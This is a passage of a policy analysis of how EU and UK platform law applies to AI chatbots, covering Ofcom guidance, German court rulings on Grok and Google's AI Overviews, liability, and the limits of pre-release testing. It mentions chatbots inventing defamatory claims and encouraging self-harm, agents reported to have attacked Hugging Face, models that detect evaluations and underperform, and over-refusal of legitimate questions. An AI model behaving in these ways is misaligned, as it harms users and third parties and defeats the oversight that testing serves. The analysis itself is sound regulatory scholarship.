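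According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025), following the guidelines is voluntary and does not guarantee compliance. But the Commission has declared that it will apply them when it judges whether a platform protects minors adequately, and has accepted that this limits its discretion.

Most of this advice concerns where the chatbot appears on the platform and how the company presents it. The Commission says much less about how the chatbot should behave once a child is talking to it. It says that AI features should suit minors' "evolving capacities" and be designed to be safe for them. Clipfield has to work out what that means when a fourteen-year-old moves from algebra questions to questions about diets.

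### Ofcom's open letter

Britain's first guidance to generative AI providers followed two distressing cases. An American teenager died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. Then, in the autumn of 2024, Ofcom learned that users of a chatbot service had created "virtual clones" of real people and dead children. These included clones of Molly Russell, who died at 14 after viewing self-harm material online, and Brianna Ghey, who was murdered at 16.

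On 8 November 2024 the regulator published Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024), addressed to all online services operating in the UK. The letter added nothing to the law, but Ofcom reminded companies that the duties in the Act are mandatory and that it was prepared to fine those that did not meet them. It described several ways in which the OSA applies to generative AI:

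- A service is user-to-user if people can share a chatbot's output with other users on it, or if several people can talk to the chatbot together in a group chat.
- It is also user-to-user if people can create their own chatbots and make them available to others. Ofcom treats whatever these chatbots write as user-generated content.
- AI-generated material that someone shares on a user-to-user service counts as user-generated content wherever they made it. A deepfake used for fraud is treated like any other fraudulent post.
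- An AI tool that searches more than one website or database is a search service.
- A service whose AI tools can generate pornographic images, video or audio must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from them.

Only user-to-user and search services have to carry out risk assessments. The rule on pornography comes from a different part of the Act, and the only duty the letter mentions under that part is age checks. A private chatbot that can make pornographic images may therefore have to check its users' ages without having to assess whether it gives dangerous advice about self-harm.

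Ofcom urged services within scope to start preparing at once. They would have to complete their first illegal-content risk assessment by mid-March 2025, take proportionate measures against the risks and make it easy for users to report harmful material. Ofcom also picked out measures from its draft codes that it thought would help: a named person accountable for compliance, well-trained and properly resourced moderators who can remove illegal posts quickly, age checks, and an easy-to-use complaints process.

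Apart from the accountable person and the age checks, these measures mainly help after something harmful has appeared. They would have helped against the clones, which a moderator could find and delete, but they would help less when a private conversation goes wrong, because the user has already read it by the time anyone complains. Ofcom did not mention red-teaming or staged release in the letter, although the Commission had recommended both for elections seven months earlier.

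### Three chatbots under the British rules

More than a year later, on 18 December 2025, Ofcom published a plainer explanation for the public, *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), which acknowledges that the Act does not cover some chatbots. A chatbot is outside the Act if it meets all three of these conditions: people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds, and it cannot generate pornographic content. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament. The government has since made plans to widen the Act.

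On Ofcom's reading, a website where anyone can write a short description of a character for others to chat with is a user-to-user service and must assess its risks. This is a broad use of "user-generated", since the character's creator may have typed only three sentences and the model writes everything the character says. But without this reading, the clones might have fallen outside the Act.

The reading works well when the character itself is the problem. If someone creates a clone of a murdered child, the site can remove it, much as it would remove a post. The reading works less well when a friendly wizard character, three hours into a conversation, encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself. A moderator checking the character library would find nothing wrong with the wizard, because its description is harmless. To prevent a repeat, the company would probably have to change the model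 or the filters around it.

It also matters who wrote the description. If the site's own staff had created the wizard, no user would have generated what it wrote, so the illegal-content assessment would not seem to cover it. Ofcom's later explanation suggests otherwise, because it says that a chatbot that is "part of" a regulated service is covered. Neither document resolves this. It would be odd for the company's duty to depend on whether a customer or an employee had invented the wizard, since the same model could write the same sentence to the same teenager in either case.

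A chatbot that searches the web is simpler to classify. Ofcom gives the example of a tool that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums, which makes it a search service. The British test is much easier to meet than the EU's, because it requires neither a search of the whole web nor a minimum number of users. A travel assistant that searches two airlines' websites for a few thousand customers would seem to qualify, but a shop's help desk that searches only the shop's own catalogue would not.

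Ofcom's two documents leave unclear whether the assessment must also cover answers that such a chatbot gives without searching. In the later explanation, Ofcom classifies the chatbot rather than each answer, which suggests that the Act covers the whole of a product that sometimes searches. But the search duties concern what people find through search, so a provider could argue that they don't cover advice the model produced entirely from its training. OpenAI could make the same argument in the EU about ChatGPT's chat function.

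The remaining case is the standalone chatbot, such as a companion app with a single character that the company designed itself. Users can talk only to the chatbot, it never searches the web, and it cannot make pornography. It meets all three of Ofcom's conditions, so the company has no duty to assess anything under the Act, even if most users are fifteen. If a user posts a screenshot of a conversation on Clipfield, Clipfield must treat it like any other post, but the chatbot company still has no duty.

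The companion app would become a user-to-user service if it let people share replies with other users inside the app or invite a friend into the conversation, even if the model stayed exactly the same. A company that wanted to avoid the Act could also remove the sharing feature, leaving its users with a more private chatbot that nobody has to assess. Whether the Act covers a chatbot is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is, but Ofcom can only enforce the definitions that Parliament wrote.

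### Assessing a model instead of a feed

By the end of 2025 most providers could tell whether the British or EU rules covered their chatbot, but they had much less help with how to assess its risks. A platform assessing its feed can count how many existing posts break the rules and how many people viewed them. A chatbot produces most of its answers only when someone asks for them, so a provider assessing it before launch has to make up the questions, and the chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time.

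Bing's transparency report shows how little the usual platform figures reveal about a chatbot. Between July and September 2024, Copilot in Bing restricted users temporarily in 24 instances and permanently in 8, every time because someone had tried to get around its safety systems. It received no appeals. Image Creator restricted access in 13,687 instances over the half-year. All these figures describe users who misused the product, and none of them measure how often Copilot misled someone who had asked an honest question. Microsoft notes in the report that its AI features generally do not carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because no user provides the output. That is a fair reading of the definition, but it means that a report designed for platforms has no obvious place for the model's own mistakes. Microsoft also wrote that it tracks how accurately it filters users' requests,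 but it published no results.

Providers can instead test the model. The Commission recommends red-teaming for elections, and Ofcom's risk-assessment guidance lists product tests among the evidence that large or risky services should consider. Ofcom has also discussed red-teaming in a series of papers on AI, but these impose no duties. A provider still has to decide how many questions to ask, in which languages, who should play the user, and how many bad answers are too many. Even if the website with the wizard sent its characters 500 opening messages about suicide and got a safe reply every time, it would learn very little about how they respond in the third hour of a conversation.

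A company would also have to decide how long its test results stay valid. Both regulators give examples of AI-related changes that can require a new assessment. Neither mentions replacing a chatbot's model, though it would be reasonable to treat that the same way. A company that updates its model every month must judge for itself whether each version needs a new assessment, or whether last year's tests are still good enough even though it no longer uses the model they were run on.

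## What changes when the provider's model produces the content?

The DSA and the OSA assume that online harm involves someone who posts, a service that spreads the post, and an audience that sees it. A chatbot that answers one person in private fits none of these assumptions well. This mismatch affects what a provider has to assess and raises the question of whether the provider is liable for the answer itself, on which two German courts disagreed in 2026.

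### A post, a service and an audience

Suppose someone with a grudge uploads a video to Clipfield falsely claiming that a court fined a local bakery for having rats. Clipfield's recommender shows the video to 10,000 people, the bakery complains, and Clipfield deletes it. Now suppose a customer asks a chatbot whether the bakery is any good, and the chatbot makes up the same fine.

The customer only asked a question and nobody posted the chatbot's claim, so there is no uploader for the bakery to sue or the company to ban. Many of the rules depend on there being an uploader, including the definition of a user-to-user service in the *Online Safety Act 2023*. Article 14 of the DSA, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Due diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires companies to publish the restrictions they place on information "provided by the recipients of the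 service", meaning its users.

The chatbot's answer also went only to the person who asked. The DSA defines dissemination to the public as making information available, at the request of the user who provided it, "to a potentially unlimited number of third parties", as worded in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*. The answer is therefore hard to place in Article 34's first group of risks, the dissemination of illegal content. The other three groups fit better because they cover negative effects, whether or not anything spreads. For example, a chatbot that gives voters the wrong registration deadline can affect an election even though it answers each voter separately.

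The chatbot can still reach an audience, but only one conversation at a time. If 10,000 people ask about the bakery over a year, perhaps 600 will read the rat story, each in different words. The bakery might lose as many customers as it would have lost to the video. But its owner can't find those conversations, a journalist can't link to them, and there is no view count. Clipfield learns about many harmful videos because strangers report them. A chatbot company gets far fewer such reports, so it has to rely more on its own tests and any conversation records it keeps.

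Removing the claim is also harder for the chatbot company, because it has no single file to delete as Clipfield does. It can add a filter that blocks the story or retrain the model, and then it has to check that the model doesn't produce the story in other words.

### The five factors in Article 34(2)

Article 34(2) of the DSA lists five parts of a service that a company must examine as possible causes of risk. A chatbot has different parts. Training shapes how the model tends to answer, including when it refuses. The company adds standing system instructions and filters, while memory carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. The DSA does not explain how the five listed parts correspond to those of a chatbot, so matching them is a matter of interpretation.

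| Factor in Article 34(2) | What it does on Clipfield | Nearest counterpart in a chatbot | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender and other algorithmic systems | Chooses the next video for each viewer | Training, and the choice of sources if the chatbot searches the web | The model writes new text instead of ranking existing items |
| Content moderation | Finds and removes users' videos | Refusals, and filters on requests and replies | No uploader to notify, and nothing to take down later |
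| Terms and their enforcement | Tells users what they may post and suspends those who break the rules | A usage policy for people, and system instructions for the model | A company can ban a user, but it can only correct a model |
| Advertising systems | Matches advertisements to viewers | Advertisements beside the answers, if the company sells them | No counterpart in a chatbot without advertising |
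| Data practices | Collects viewing histories and profiles | Training data, stored conversations and memory | Training data also describes people who have never used the service |

For a chatbot, training matters most, but the DSA's list doesn't mention it. Training probably counts as an "other relevant algorithmic system". The list is also open-ended. Yaşar quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec, who writes that the DSA "does not exhaustively enumerate" the parts of a service that matter. But a recommender is much easier to study than a model's training. Clipfield can show the same videos under its old and new settings and compare what people watch. A provider that retrains a model to be more careful about medicines may also change how it answers questions about cooking or alcohol.

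Rules designed for recommenders can produce odd results when applied to chatbots. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of their recommender that does not rely on profiling (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Clipfield could offer a feed sorted by date. A chatbot's closest equivalent would be a switch that turns memory off. The model would still adapt to everything the person had typed in the current conversation, and a chatbot that ignored those messages would be useless.

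A gap in how the two laws treat advertising could matter more. Article 26(3) of the DSA bans online platforms from targeting advertisements at people by profiling them with sensitive data, such as information about their health or religion. The EU's data protection board explains in draft guidelines (EDPB (2025)) that this ban applies even where data protection law would otherwise allow a platform to use the data. But the ban doesn't obviously apply to ChatGPT, because the Commission designated it as a search engine, not an online platform. Yet people tell chatbots far more about their illnesses than they would tell a video site. OpenAI would still have to follow data protection law and consider its advertising in its risk assessment.

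Article 34(2) also requires companies to consider deliberate manipulation, the speed at which material spreads, and differences between languages. Manipulation applies to models because some users trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Language differences also apply, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and grant it in Hungarian. The speed of spread has little relevance to a private conversation.

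A chatbot company could complete most of the assessment without asking how often its chatbot makes false claims about bakeries. None of the five factors directly addresses the company's own mistakes, because the factors were designed for hosts, which make few statements of their own. A careful company would cover those mistakes under the factor on algorithmic systems.

### The hosting exemption

A video site can't check every claim in every upload before publishing it, so Article 6 of the DSA protects a host from liability unless it knows about illegal material and fails to act quickly. Under this rule, Clipfield would not owe the bakery damages for a video it knew nothing about, though a court could still order Clipfield to remove it.

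The exemption protects hosts that stay neutral. Under Recital 18 of the DSA, a company loses it by playing an "active role" that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the information. Clipfield probably wouldn't lose its protection for automatic ranking alone, but it might if it helped a particular business script and promote a misleading video.

A chatbot company may not qualify for the exemption at all, because the recital also excludes information that the provider itself supplies. If the story about the rats is the company's own statement, the company was never hosting it, so the exemption does not apply. The bakery would still need a legal claim, such as defamation, but it would not have to show that the company ignored a complaint.

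### Is a chatbot's answer the provider's own statement?

The Hamburg regional court gave an early answer in a case about Grok. On 6 August 2025 the @grok account replied to a user on X with a list of German organisations it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denied receiving any public money. On 23 September the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbade xAI to repeat the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation (LG Hamburg, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* summarises the case in English.

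The court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, because users would still read it as a statement of fact, especially since Grok described its answers as fact-based. It also found that xAI had made the statements its own by presenting them on an account it ran. This part of the order is only three short paragraphs long, and the court issued it without a hearing. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The case was also unusually easy because Grok had posted publicly from xAI's account, so it is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a private answer.

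A Munich court examined the question much more thoroughly on 28 May 2026, in LG München I (2026). Two related publishing companies had complained about Google's AI Overviews, the written summaries above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the summary began "Yes". It connected the publisher with subscription traps, listed typical signs of the scam and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's article about other companies, didn't mention the publishers.

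PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court concluded the AI summaries were Google's own statements, so the hosting exemption did not apply. It identifies three arguments in the judgment. First, Google's AI had presented the results in its own words and order. Second, it had made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Third, if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have had no remedy, because they couldn't sue the websites for something the websites hadn't written.

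Google argued that users could see the links and check the summary themselves. The court replied that a false statement is not acceptable just because readers could discover that it is false. German courts already apply this reasoning to newspaper front pages, since many people read only the headline. The judges added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check them against the links.

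Germany's highest civil court had been more lenient towards Google in two earlier cases. In 2018 it held that a search engine need not check the pages it lists until someone reports an obvious violation, because it usually has no contact with their authors and couldn't operate if it had to check them all. In 2013 it held that autocomplete was not purely passive, so Google was responsible for the suggestions in principle, but generally only after someone had complained. The Munich judges thought a summary went further than search listings or autocomplete, because it answers the user's question and Google can compare the answer with the pages it draws on.

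The judges thought a company might have to check its AI's statements only after a complaint, but they did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained and Google had not checked. If later courts adopt this limit, liability for a chatbot's own statements could in practice be much like liability for hosting.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" but not the theory of liability. Google plans to appeal and describes the errors as "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*.

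Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same product. The claimant in LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) sold branded perfumes and objected to AI summaries that named cheap imitations of them. It argued that Google played an active role because Google trained the AI, decided which web pages it could draw on, laid out the answers and placed them above the ordinary results. The court found instead that a reasonable user would see only a "new search result format", and that Google had no decisive influence over the content, which depended on what others had published.

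The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* concludes that the question of liability is still wide open. The two rulings do conflict, but less than they appear to. The Berlin case was about trademarks, where the test is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and the perfume company did not complain that the AI had made anything up. A court could follow both rulings by treating a faithful summary as a search result and an invented accusation as Google's own statement. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the common principle is that courts stop treating a service as a neutral intermediary once they understand the output as the service's own statement.

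The judges disagree about control. The Munich judges stressed that only Google could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that Google did not steer the content of any answer. Both descriptions are accurate, because Google controls how the system works in general but does not decide what it will write about a particular publisher in a given answer.

The provider of a chatbot that answers without searching would find it difficult to rely on the Berlin ruling. That court inferred from the links, previews and search page that users knew they were reading other people's material. When such a chatbot generates a false claim that the bakery was fined, there are no linked pages, and it is hard to attribute the claim to anyone but the provider.

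The Munich ruling could also help companies that want to avoid the DSA. If a chatbot's answers are its provider's own statements, the provider looks less like an intermediary, and critics already doubt that ChatGPT is one. But a company can be an intermediary for some of its services and an author for others. The Munich court refused Google the exemption for particular summaries without suggesting that Google Search was no longer a search engine.

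American courts have gone less far. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a lawsuit over Google's former chatbot Bard, which had allegedly invented sexual assault accusations against him. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation law and postponed the new questions about AI, including one about Google's state of mind. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) discusses Starbuck's theory for proving "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Starbuck alleges that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its AI, and his evidence is that the chatbot told him so. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

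### Whose intention counts when software writes the text?

The Munich court did not have to consider what anyone at Google intended, because the publishers wanted an injunction, which does not require fault under German law. Intent is much harder to avoid under the OSA, which defines illegal content through criminal offences, and most offences require a particular state of mind. OSA Network's *Annex D illegal content judgements guidance* points out that the offence lies in what someone does with content, such as publishing or possessing it, rather than in the content alone.

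Under section 192 of the Act, a service must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer three things, a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. Ofcom's *Illegal content judgements guidance* says the service must be able to infer that someone carried out the prohibited conduct, that they had the required state of mind, and that no defence is likely to succeed. When a stranger sends a teenager messages urging him to kill himself, a moderator can usually infer the stranger's intention from the messages.

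The same inference may fail when a model writes the messages. If the friendly wizard had encouraged the lonely teenager to take his own life, its words might have been identical to the stranger's. But in England and Wales, encouraging suicide is an offence only if the person intends to do so. The wizard's creator didn't intend that, the company almost certainly didn't, and the model is not a person who can commit an offence.

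Under section 59(12) of the Act, content can still amount to an offence when a bot generates it. Winston Taylor's *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026) argues that this provision deals only with the conduct, and that the Act does not expressly settle whose state of mind counts. But section 192(7) partly settles this by requiring a service to consider the state of mind of the person "who may be assumed to control the bot or tool", or of the person who actually controls it if the service knows who that is.

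This works well for a bot that posts links to a fake bank, because a moderator can safely assume that whoever wrote the script to steal passwords meant to commit fraud. It works badly for the wizard character. If the creator controls the character, the moderator finds no criminal intent. If the company controls it, the company has to ask whether it intended to encourage suicide itself, and it is unlikely to decide that it did. Winston Taylor also thinks intent is easier to infer from a chatbot that follows fixed rules than from an AI whose replies are less predictable.

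Intent is less of a problem when a user wants the harmful result. Under section 55(4) of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, content that a user generates with an automated tool counts as the user's own. If someone uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate and shares it on Clipfield, Clipfield can look at that person's intentions. Ofcom can therefore use the Act against many deliberate abuses of AI, but cases in which nobody meant any harm are difficult.

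Under another part of section 55(4), a bot can count as a user only if the service's provider doesn't control it. Winston Taylor concludes that what a provider's own chatbot writes on a user-to-user service is not user-generated content, so the provider may have no duty to act on it even if the tool belongs in the risk assessment. On that reading, a wizard created by the site's own staff falls outside the definition of illegal content regardless of intent. Search services have no such limit, because the Act defines their results as whatever the search engine presents in response to a request.

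The children's assessment does not depend on intent, since content that promotes suicide is harmful to children whatever its author meant. On a user-to-user service, however, it still covers only user-generated content. Intent matters less under the DSA because three of its four groups of risk include harm from lawful content. A designated service would have to consider the wizard's effect on teenagers' well-being, but would not have to decide whether anyone had committed a crime.

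A US federal appeals court has faced a related problem with AI agents, which carry out computer tasks for their users. Techdirt reported in August 2026 that the court had ruled that under the US hacking law, a person rather than the agent gains access to a computer. Techdirt's writer thought the hard part would be "figuring out which person" that is.

### Does more control justify stricter duties?

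A model provider has far more control over what its chatbot writes than Clipfield has over what people upload. It chooses the training data, decides what the model should refuse, and can test the model before anyone uses it. If the law requires a host to reduce risks that other people create, it seems reasonable to expect at least as much from a company whose own product creates them. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) argues for holding companies accountable in this way.

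The opposite argument is based on how little a provider knows about each answer. Unlike an author, who decides what to write and usually reads it before publishing, nobody at OpenAI reads ChatGPT's replies before they appear. The same question can also produce different replies, and users steer the conversation. OpenAI has used part of this argument in a Florida lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out a mass shooting at a university in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

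How much responsibility the user bears depends on what the user did. If someone spends an hour tricking a model into explaining how to make a weapon, much of the blame belongs to that person. The bakery's customer, who only asked whether the bakery was any good, deserves far less. When a user asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, the woman had no part in the request, so blaming the user doesn't justify letting the company ignore the risk to her.

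Unpredictability is a better argument against liability for single answers than against risk assessment. A water company can't inspect every glass of water, but it can test its supply and fix the treatment works. In the same way, a provider may be unable to predict what its chatbot will tell the next customer about the bakery, yet still learn from tests that the chatbot invents court cases about small businesses in 6% of answers. It could then reduce that rate. (How far such tests can reveal harm before release is a separate problem.)

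The two arguments therefore mostly support different rules. Control is a good reason to make providers assess and reduce risks, and to expect more testing from them than from a host. If a provider took sensible precautions, unpredictability is a good reason not to fine it for one bad answer. It is less clear who should pay when those precautions fail. There is still a case for compensation even when a fine would be unfair, because the bakery has lost customers through no fault of its own and the provider is better placed to bear the cost.

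### Would vague duties make chatbots refuse too much?

A nurse might ask how much paracetamol is fatal, a novelist might want help writing a convincing poisoning, and a worried father might ask how teenagers hide self-harm. A provider that risks a large fine for a dangerous answer but no penalty for an unhelpful one has an obvious reason to refuse all three. A vaguer duty is likely to make the provider more cautious. Campaigners raise a similar concern about platforms. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* examines how the OSA affects moderation decisions and, through them, users' rights and freedoms.

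Excessive refusals may be harder to notice than excessive removals. When Clipfield deletes a lawful video, the uploader knows it is gone, and the DSA entitles them to reasons and a way to complain. When the model refuses to answer the nurse, the nurse may not know whether a law, a company policy or a faulty filter caused the refusal. The DSA's rules on moderation protect information that users provide, so they do not clearly cover an answer the model refuses to give.

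The Munich judgment offers providers little help. The court held Google responsible for its AI's statements and gave Google's own freedom of expression less weight than usual, because the opinion came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. That reasoning makes sense when a company is defending a false accusation, but it does not cover the nurse's own interest in receiving accurate information.

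The best reply to the objection is that the DSA already treats lost speech as a risk. A company must consider fundamental rights, including free expression, both when it assesses risks and when it chooses mitigations. A provider that made its chatbot refuse every question about medicines would therefore create another risk to assess. It could measure that risk fairly easily by asking each new version several hundred legitimate questions like the nurse's and counting the refusals.

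The reply is convincing as a reading of the law but less convincing as a prediction of what companies will do. The Commission's actions over Grok, Bing and Temu all concerned too little protection, and companies will notice that. The reply is weaker still under British law. Section 22 of the OSA requires services to have particular regard to freedom of expression when they choose safety measures, but the illegal content risk assessment covers crime and harm and doesn't require a company to count the lawful answers its users didn't get.

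Lawmakers can't solve this just by writing more detailed rules. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, thinks the OSA is already too prescriptive and would prefer laws that set objectives, partly because new technology makes detailed rules outdated sooner. But an objective such as "protect users from harm" would encourage the caution that worries free-expression groups. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking providers for results on both dangerous answers and needless refusals, so that they couldn't improve the first by ignoring the second.

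## How much harm can a model provider foresee?

If a chatbot invents court cases in 6% of its answers about small businesses, a provider that asks it fifty questions on that subject has about a 95% chance of catching the problem at least once. Harms that are rare, that take hours of conversation to develop, or that come from uses nobody thought of are much harder to find. The DSA, the OSA and the AI Act all require companies to anticipate harms, but each law words the requirement differently.

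### The wording of the three laws

The DSA requires the largest services to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" for three of its four groups of risk. The remaining group is the spread of illegal content, and the text of Article 34 in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* attaches no test of foreseeability to it. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Adding "reasonably" probably changes little, because the DSA also expects an assessment to be diligent and proportionate, and that hardly requires predicting harm that no sensible person could foresee.

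Section 9 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires providers to assess the "level of risk" of various harms and the seriousness of the harm that "might be suffered", but it doesn't use the word "foreseeable". In an amendment that appears in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, Lord Stevenson of Balmacara and three other peers proposed a list of purposes that included reducing "the risk of reasonably foreseeable harm". The Act as passed refers only to "the risks of harm", according to Ofcom's *Annex 2 legal framework*.

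Read literally, "might" is the widest of the three tests, since a harm can be possible without being foreseeable. But section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* ties much of the duty to reduce harm to the risks "as identified in the most recent illegal content risk assessment". If a provider never thought of a risk, Ofcom may do better to argue that the assessment wasn't "suitable and sufficient", which again depends on what the provider ought to have thought of.

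In practice, European regulators have focused more on past harm than on future harm. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, limited its first report on systemic risks to those that had already materialised. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises this choice for narrowing a law meant to anticipate harm. The choice matters more for chatbots than for social networks, because chatbots have a much shorter history.

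### Foreseeable by whom, in how much detail, and when?

None of the three laws specifies whether foresight means what the provider itself expected or what a careful company in its position would have expected. On the first reading, a provider could protect itself by not looking for risks. But the laws use words such as "diligently", "suitable and sufficient" and "reasonably", which all point to the second reading.

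The EU expects more foresight from providers of the most capable models. Teichmann explains in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that they must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and take measures that reflect the state of the art. One voluntary way to comply with the AI Act is to follow the EU's code of practice. Providers that sign it agree, under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, to use state-of-the-art tests and to consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, including those of other companies.

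How detailed a prediction is matters just as much. Suppose the friendly wizard from the character website encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself. Nobody could have predicted that exact conversation, and the obvious prediction that a chatbot might say something harmful to someone is too general to act on. A more useful prediction is that a character designed for long, affectionate conversations may stop directing a distressed teenager to help after the first hour. The provider can test for that and change the product. The OSA works at roughly this level of detail, because it requires companies to assess each kind of priority illegal content separately.

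What a provider can foresee also changes over time. At launch it may know only that some users will be violent, but six months later it may hold one user's conversations about a particular victim. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, a California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI knew a woman's stalker was dangerous. British Columbia has sued the company over a mass school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Both allegations concern what OpenAI learned from running ChatGPT, so neither depends on it having predicted the crime before release.

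### Why models are harder to predict than feeds

When Clipfield adds live streaming, it has years of complaints to learn from, and people can use video in only a limited number of ways. A general-purpose model has no such limited set of uses. It can help one person with algebra and discuss a grudge with another. Bloomberg Government describes a group of court cases about whether conversations with ChatGPT are inflaming real-world violence, including a murder-suicide. The allegations may fail, but they concern uses far from the homework and office work a provider would list first.

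Some abilities are discovered only after release. X's users found that Grok would undress people in photographs, which the published risk reports had not mentioned. Even if the ability surprised the company, that does not make it unforeseeable, because a competent tester would try that request on any tool that edits photographs of people.

Progress on ordinary abilities is also fairly regular. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), researchers hid most of a newly released model's scores on standard tests and predicted them from the remaining scores and older models' results. With one visible score, the typical error was about 23% for DeepSeek-R1 and 14% for GPT-4.5. With ten, it fell to about 5% and 3%. A provider can therefore often tell roughly how capable a new model will be before running every test. But the method works only for abilities that already have a test, and a test score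 doesn't show how often the model will harm anyone.

Other people also change the product. A downstream provider may give the model new instructions or connect it to a customer database, and people who download its weights can retrain it. Users, not the chatbot company, created the "virtual clones" of dead children in 2024. Under the EU code, a provider's assessment should cover other software that people may integrate the model into, but only "as reasonably foreseeable". A model provider can foresee that someone will build a companion app on its model, but not easily what that company will tell the companion to say when a user tries to leave.

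Agents are probably the hardest case, because they may take hundreds of steps on a task with little supervision, and small risks add up. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, independent of the other steps, a task with 200 steps has an 18% chance of at least one. Agents can also affect systems unrelated to the person who gave them the task. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in an intrusion that lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI was still testing the models and had not released them.

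Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the influences on systemic risk, and recognises that such risks can arise at any point in the model's life. Duties under the platform laws begin later, when there is a service with users.

### What 10,000 clean tests prove

Suppose a provider wants to know how often its new chatbot encourages self-harm. It runs 10,000 test conversations, chosen at random from the kinds people will really have, and finds no failures. The true rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations, the chance of 10,000 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*)^10,000. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

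(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and dividing it by the number of tests gives the bound for any large number of clean tests. If people then have 100 million conversations with the chatbot, the bound allows up to 30,000 failures. There may be none, but the provider can't determine that from the tests.

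The provider would need about 30 million clean tests to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10 million, or ten failures in 100 million conversations. At one minute per conversation, checking them by hand would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working for a year. In practice the provider would use another model to check the conversations, and checkers make mistakes. If the checker misses half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from 10,000 clean tests doubles to 6 in 10,000. The 500 safe replies from the website with the wizard are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6 in 1,000, and that figure covers only opening messages.

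A provider can get more from its tests than these numbers imply by concentrating them where it expects harm. Suppose distressed teenagers account for 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the chatbot encourages self-harm only in those. If the provider runs all 10,000 tests on such conversations and finds no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000 for that group and 3 in 10 million for all conversations. The overall bound is a thousand times lower than it would be if the provider had spread the same tests evenly. This method works only for harms the provider has thought of, because it must know which conversations are dangerous and how common they are.

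Predicting harm from tests also requires the tests to resemble real use, and they usually don't. The questions that staff write before launch tend to be short, clear and in English. If 10,000 prompts are variations on fifty templates, the provider may learn little more from them than from fifty tests. Once the product is public, someone who wants a forbidden answer will keep rewording the request until one version works and then post it online, where thousands of people can copy it. Red-teaming has the opposite problem because its questions are much more hostile than average. It can show that a failure is possible, but the share of attacks that succeed doesn't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

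A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. The EU code's glossary lists "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing" as a form of deception. Under the code, providers should show that a test result can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test, for example by documenting how the test setting differs from the real world.

### Testing on old conversations

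Providers can make pre-release tests closer to real use by reusing conversations from an earlier model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model writes the next reply in each of a random sample of conversations people had with the previous version of a chatbot. The researchers count how often it misbehaves and use this to predict its behaviour after release. They compared predictions with what happened for 60 pairs, each consisting of a type of misbehaviour and a model launch. They did this in retrospect for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but made the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome, which is stronger evidence.

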